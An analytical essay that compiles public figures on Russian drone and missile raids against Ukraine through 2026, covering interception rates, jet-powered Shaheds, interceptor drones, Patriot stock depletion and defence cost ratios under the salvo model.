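Most of the weapons are Shahed drones, propeller-driven aircraft that fly hundreds of kilometers and explode on impact. Russia got the design from Iran and now builds its own version, the Geran. Russia sends cheap decoys along with the drones.

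Almost all public data on Russian air attacks on Ukraine come from the Ukrainian Air Force's daily reports of how many drones and missiles it detected and stopped. The *Russian Firepower Strike Tracker*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, uses a dataset that one person compiled from these reports. CSIS checked that the dataset matches the reports, but that doesn't show the reports are accurate.

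The next table combines counts from several compilers. Ukrinform's *Russia used about 500 drones to attack Ukraine in September* is undated but appears to describe 2023. CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025) gives a figure for October 2024, and Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) covers 2025. The 2026 figures come from two issues of a monthly newsletter on the air war, one from the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), a German political foundation, and the other by Welsch (2026), *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*. The November count comes from *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* by Owl Insight (2026), an anonymous compiler.

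| Month | Drones launched | Share stopped | Got through | Compiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 500 | Not given | Not given | Ukrinform |
| October 2024 | About 1,900 | Not given | Not given | CSIS |
| February 2025 | 3,904 | 97% | 102 | Anokhin |
| April 2025 | 2,422 | 84% | 379 | Anokhin |
| July 2025 | 6,297 | 89% | 723 | Anokhin |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 81% | 989 | Anokhin |
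| January 2026 | 4,442 | 83% | About 755 | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| May 2026 | 7,503 | 91.5% | 634 | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| July 2026 | 4,861 | 87% | About 640 | Welsch |
| November 2026 | 6,421 | 82% | 1,137 | Owl Insight |

Anokhin's launch counts are fairly close to those from British intelligence. According to The Washington Times (2025), British intelligence counted about 5,500 drones in September 2025 and 4,410 in August, while Anokhin reports 5,643 and 4,128.

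The interception counts are less reliable. Using CSIS data, Black Country Radio (2025) reported that Ukraine destroyed about 64% of the drones in 2025, compared with 87% in Anokhin's table. The gap probably comes from drones that went missing, often because of jamming, which some compilers count as stopped. For October 2026, OBOZ.UA's *Росія намагається протиснути Київ каталізацією терору* (2026) implies that 782 drones got through, while the General Staff's figures in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) imply 1,614. When two months' counts come from different compilers, a change of less than a factor of two may not be real.

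A drone that got through also didn't necessarily hit anything. Anokhin calls these drones hits, but his hits and interceptions add up exactly to the launches every month, so his hits are the drones that Ukraine did not report stopping. In June 2026, 571 drones got through and struck 485 objects, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XVIII*.

### Three shifts that size doesn't explain

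No single curve relating the number of drones getting through to the size of the attack could produce the changes seen in these three periods. From February to July 2025, launches rose by 61% and the number getting through rose sevenfold. From October 2025 to May 2026, launches rose by 42% and the number getting through fell by 36%. From May to November 2026, launches fell by 14% and the number getting through rose by 79%.

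CSIS's *The New Salvo War* (2025) reports that the average large wave grew from about 100 weapons in 2022 to nearly 300 in 2025, while the drones' hit rate rose from under 10% to about 20%. It attributes the higher hit rate to Russian adaptation, as drones began flying overlapping routes at staggered times and some flew higher, where radar coverage had gaps. Anokhin also credits antennas that resist jamming and cameras that let operators steer around defenses, but he considers the constant use of many drones, which drains air defenses, the most important factor.

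In April 2025, Russia launched 42% fewer drones than in March, yet the share getting through rose from 9% to 16%. This is evidence against exhaustion as the main cause, because the defense should then have done better with fewer drones to stop, unless March had left it short of ammunition.

Ukraine caused the second shift by building interceptor drones in large numbers. When a radar team spots a Shahed, a crew launches a small drone toward it. The operator finds the Shahed through the drone's camera, approaches from behind, and rams it or explodes nearby. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XIV* (2026) reports that interceptor drones made about a third of drone interceptions by February 2026. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that sorties rose by nearly 55% in March and that by May the interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. The share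 of drones stopped reached 91.5% in May, the month with the most launches. The defender gained in this period as both sides used more drones.

Ukraine's interceptors mostly work like small, slow missiles that operators use once, and Ukraine gained because they were cheap enough to use against every Shahed. This differs from the saturation by drone swarms that Garfinkel and Dafoe had in mind.

#### Faster drones

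Russia then made its Shahed drones faster. The old Shahed flew at up to 200 km/h, so an interceptor had to be only about 30 km/h faster to catch it. The new jet-powered versions exceed 800 km/h, according to Moskalenko (2026), *Russia's faster Shaheds could rival ballistic missiles this winter*. Even to catch them while they turn or slow down, interceptors would need to reach at least 450 km/h.

Harasym and colleagues count about 350 jet drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July. In UA.News' *Ukraine shoots down up to 85% of Russia's jet-powered drones*, an Air Force spokesman gives 2,800 for August and more than 3,500 for September. He says Ukraine stopped about 40% of them in July and 60% in August. (If 900 of July's 1,500 had got through, they would outnumber all the drones in the table that got through that month, so the 40% may describe only the first weeks.)

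We can use Owl Insight's November figures to separate the change in technology from the change in numbers. Ukraine stopped 73% of 2,809 jet drones and 89% of the other 3,612. If it had stopped jet drones at the same rate as the others, about 690 drones would have got through instead of 1,137. The new engines account for roughly 440 of the drones that got through, nearly all of the increase since May. The Conflict Intelligence Team (2026), a research group that follows the war, also links the decline in the interception rate from 92% in May to 83% in August to the shrinking share of conventional Shaheds.

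Defenders can also fire fewer rounds at faster drones. A drone takes two hours to cover 400 km at 200 km/h, but half an hour at 800 km/h. Jet drones therefore bring the contest closer to the basic salvo model, in which attackers gain from scale.

Ukraine's air defenses have been adapting again. They stopped 77% of 1,126 jet drones in the week of November 22–28, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* reports that fighter aircraft shoot down many of these drones, and that Ukraine also uses guns and new interceptor drones.

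### Large raids compared with small ones

Comparing nights within one month is a better test of the effect of raid size, because the equipment on both sides hardly changes. Anokhin lists four massive raids in December 2025, with 465 to 653 drones each. The next table compares them with the other 27 nights, whose figures are calculated from his monthly totals.

| | Drones per night | Got through per night | Share getting through |
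|---|---|---|---|
| Four massive raids | 568 | 43 | 8% |
| Other nights | 106 | 26 | 25% |

The massive raids had more than five times as many drones, but only 1.6 times as many got through. Anokhin finds low hit rates in mass attacks even when he counts only strike drones, so decoys don't explain the difference.

The pattern continued in 2026. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 93% to 96% of drones in the largest raids of June and early July, compared with 90.1% for June as a whole. Raids of more than 400 drones had become less common earlier in the year, and the foundation presumes this was because launching more drones hadn't made raids more successful.

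So drone hits grew much more slowly than raids did. But small raids often strike cities near the border or the front, such as Kharkiv and Sumy, where drones spend only a few minutes over defended territory. Large raids go deeper, toward Kyiv and other heavily defended places. A drone in a large raid may therefore fail because it flies further, rather than because the raid is large. CSIS's *The Geography of Coercion* lists other influences on where and when Russia attacks, including winter campaigns against the power grid and routes through Belarus.

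The drones also help other weapons. Anokhin notes that raids of more than 400 drones usually accompany missiles and serve mainly to exhaust the defenses, so their benefit to Russia may appear in the missile figures rather than the drone figures. CSIS's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos* looked for such an effect in data from September 2022 to October 2024. The type of weapon predicted interception much better than the number launched that day, which mattered mainly in salvos of more than about 150. But CSIS had no data on launch times, launch sites or weather, and could control only roughly for improvements in Ukraine's defenses. Raids of 150, which were exceptional during that period, have also since become ordinary.

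### Missiles and the supply of interceptors

Drones made up 93% of the weapons Russia launched in July 2026, but only 28% of the destructive power that got through Ukraine's defenses. Missiles made up the rest, and Ukraine has been much worse at stopping them.

| Period | Cruise missiles stopped | Ballistic missiles stopped | Compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 88% | 44% | Kyiv Dialogue |
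| July 2026 | 68% | 28% | Welsch |
| September to November 2026 | Not given | 8% | NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) |

(Cruise missiles fly like aircraft. Ballistic missiles climb high and fall on their targets at several times the speed of sound. The 8% also includes hypersonic missiles.)

These figures are also disputed. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (2026) gives 10.2% for ballistic missiles in 2026, well below Welsch's figure for July. It finds the same trend, though, and reports that ballistic launches grew by more than 700% between 2023 and 2025.

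Here, the number of missiles getting through rose faster than the number launched. Welsch counts 123 ballistic missiles launched in July 2026, of which about 89 got through. About 69 would have got through at August 2025's interception rate, and about 113 at the autumn rate.

This doesn't show that growth on both sides favors the attacker, however, because the defender's supply didn't keep up. Ukraine relies on Patriot, an American air defense system, for most of its ballistic missile defense, and has run short of interceptors. Kyiv Post's *Russian Missile Bombardment Exploits Ukraine Air Defense Ammo Shortages* (2026) also blames a lack of ammunition for Ukraine's declining success that January against cruise missiles, which are easier targets. Welsch cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that Russia has prioritized missile production since the spring to exploit the shortage.

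Russia also made its missiles harder to hit by steepening their final approach. It is hard to tell how much each of the two causes contributed without knowing how many interceptors Ukraine fired. If an interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping its target, Ukraine would have to fire about one for every nine missiles to stop 8% of them. If the steeper approach halved that chance, Ukraine would have to fire one for every four or five.

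How fast each side can fire depends largely on production. Welsch reports that Russia makes about 65 Iskander-M ballistic missiles a month. Firing two interceptors at each would use about 1,560 a year, equal to two-thirds of the American stock of the newest Patriot interceptor before the 2026 war with Iran. Russia's drone launches leveled off at an average of 5,340 a month in the second half of 2025, which Anokhin thinks could reflect limits on production or components. Russia's production of jet drones depends on costly engines from China.

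### Iran's attacks and the Red Sea

Iran's attacks on Israel also varied in both scale and type of weapon, which makes the effect of scale hard to isolate. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles, and Israel said that it and its allies stopped 99% of them. More than half were drones that took hours to arrive. In June 2025 Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles in 12 days, and Israeli officials put the interception rate at about 86%. If that rate covers every missile, about 77 got through, but it may exclude some that were heading for open ground, which Israel doesn't try to stop.

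Stopping them used up a lot of American interceptors. According to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, the United States reportedly fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors, which target ballistic missiles near the end of their flight, and about 80 ship-launched SM-3s. Israel also fired its own interceptors.

The Red Sea provides weaker evidence about large attacks, because the Houthi movement in Yemen has mostly fired a few drones or missiles at a time since it began attacking ships there in late 2023. In January 2025 an American admiral said that Navy ships had fired about 220 missiles and 160 gun rounds in defense over 15 months. No attack is known to have hit an American warship, but by July 2025 the Houthis had sunk four merchant ships, which had little protection.

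Small Wars Journal reports that in the first 39 days of the war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, the United States used 1,060 to 1,430 of its 2,330 PAC-3 MSE interceptors, the newest Patriot type. At that rate, the remainder would have lasted another 25 to 47 days. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that Patriot and THAAD stocks will take three years or more to recover, and SM-3 and SM-6 stocks about two years.

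Estimates of how many interceptors the United States has used vary widely. In April, The Jerusalem Post reported a CSIS estimate that the United States had used almost half of its Patriot interceptors, at least half of its THAADs and around 20% of its SM-3s and SM-6s. By July, according to Army Times (2026), CSIS put Patriot use at 65% but estimated that THAAD stocks had fallen by only 38%, leaving 234 to 278. Payne Institute's *US Burned Through Up to 80% of THAAD Missiles in Iran War* (2026) gives a much higher upper estimate for THAAD. The estimates may differ partly because they assume different prewar stocks, the size of which is secret.

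Expensive interceptors also failed to stop some cheap drones. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* reports that Iranian drones got through American defenses in the Gulf and did billions of dollars in damage, and that Ukrainian specialists and interceptor drones then came to help protect American bases.

### When the cost ratio misleads

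A PAC-3 MSE, an interceptor for the Patriot system, costs $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) puts a Shahed-136 at $50,000 to $70,000 and a Gerbera, a common decoy, at $2,000 to $3,000. Firing one PAC-3 MSE at one Shahed therefore costs the defender 56 to 78 times what the drone cost the attacker. This fails Nitze's test, which requires extra defense to be cheaper than extra offense.

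But the war also supports Costlow's objection to that test, because some targets are worth far more than any interceptor. Welsch reports that Ukrainian attacks had hit at least 20 sites of the Russian online retailer Wildberries by August, and that the goods destroyed by the end of July were worth more than €2 billion. That is roughly €100 million a site, or more than 20 times the price of a Patriot interceptor, so protecting even one warehouse would have justified the expense.

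Using an interceptor can also cost a defender more than its price. When interceptors can't be replaced quickly, the cost of using one is the loss it could have prevented later. Suppose a defender has one Patriot interceptor left, with a 70% chance of stopping anything it is fired at. Tonight a drone threatens a $20 million warehouse, and tomorrow a ballistic missile will threaten a $200 million power station. On average, firing tonight saves $14 million, far more than the interceptor's price, but keeping it for the missile saves $140 million.

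The ratio matters most in long campaigns. If Ukraine fired a Patriot PAC-3 MSE interceptor at each of 5,000 drones a month, it would spend $19.5 billion a month and use up the American pre-war stock of these interceptors in two weeks. Russia would spend less than $200 million a month on the drones.

Interceptor drones reverse this arithmetic. Public reports usually put their price at a few thousand dollars. If one costs $3,000 and succeeds half the time, the defender pays an average of $6,000 per target stopped. The attacker pays an average of about $37,000 per launch if 60% are Shaheds and 40% are decoys. At these prices, Ukraine could afford to match any increase in slow drones. But the price leaves out radars and trained crews, and Ukraine needs crews all over the country because each can reach only the drones that pass nearby. Rain, fog and low cloud also make targets hard for operators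 to see.

Guns fire cheap ammunition and can engage many drones, but each gun protects only a small area. Ukraine uses systems such as the German-made Gepard, and *The New Salvo War* describes Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian turret that uses AI to find and shoot drones without a human operator. A defender who relies on guns can shoot down additional drones at little cost, but protecting additional targets is expensive because it requires more guns.

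Interceptors fast enough to catch jet drones are still new, so Ukraine also has to use missiles and aircraft, which cost more. The Air Force spokesman said in October that the supply of such weapons wasn't growing, although Russia was launching more drones.

Ukraine's own campaign shows how much the choice of target matters. Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026) reports that Russia claimed to have shot down 537 drones a day in November 2026, up from 118 early in the year. Russia doesn't report how many got through, and Owl Insight considers its figures heavily manipulated. If the November total is accurate and Russia stopped 95% of drones, more than 800 still got through. *Deep Strikes in November* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, says that attacks that month affected around 60% of Russia's oil refining capacity. "Affected" may mean anything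 from a small fire to a long shutdown. But refineries are so large and few that a modest number of hits on them can matter more than hundreds scattered over other targets.

### Data that could settle the question

The most important missing number is how many interceptors of each kind the defender fired in each raid. The salvo model relates hits to interceptors per missile, but the public record includes only the number of missiles. A low interception rate could therefore mean that the defender ran out of interceptors, saved some for a later attack, or fired and missed.

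Researchers would also need to know each drone's target and type. They could then compare raids on the same city in the same month, with the same mix of weapons and similar weather, so that the raids differed mainly in size. Satellite images of damage would be a better measure of hits than the number of drones that the Air Force didn't report stopping.

Both militaries probably have most of these records but are unlikely to publish them during the war. If they ever do, researchers could use them to test the salvo model, which predicts that when a raid on Kyiv doubled in size and Ukraine fired twice as many interceptors at it, the number of hits also doubled. A smaller increase would mean that Ukraine's defenses gained from scale, and a larger one would mean that they were being overwhelmed even with enough ammunition.
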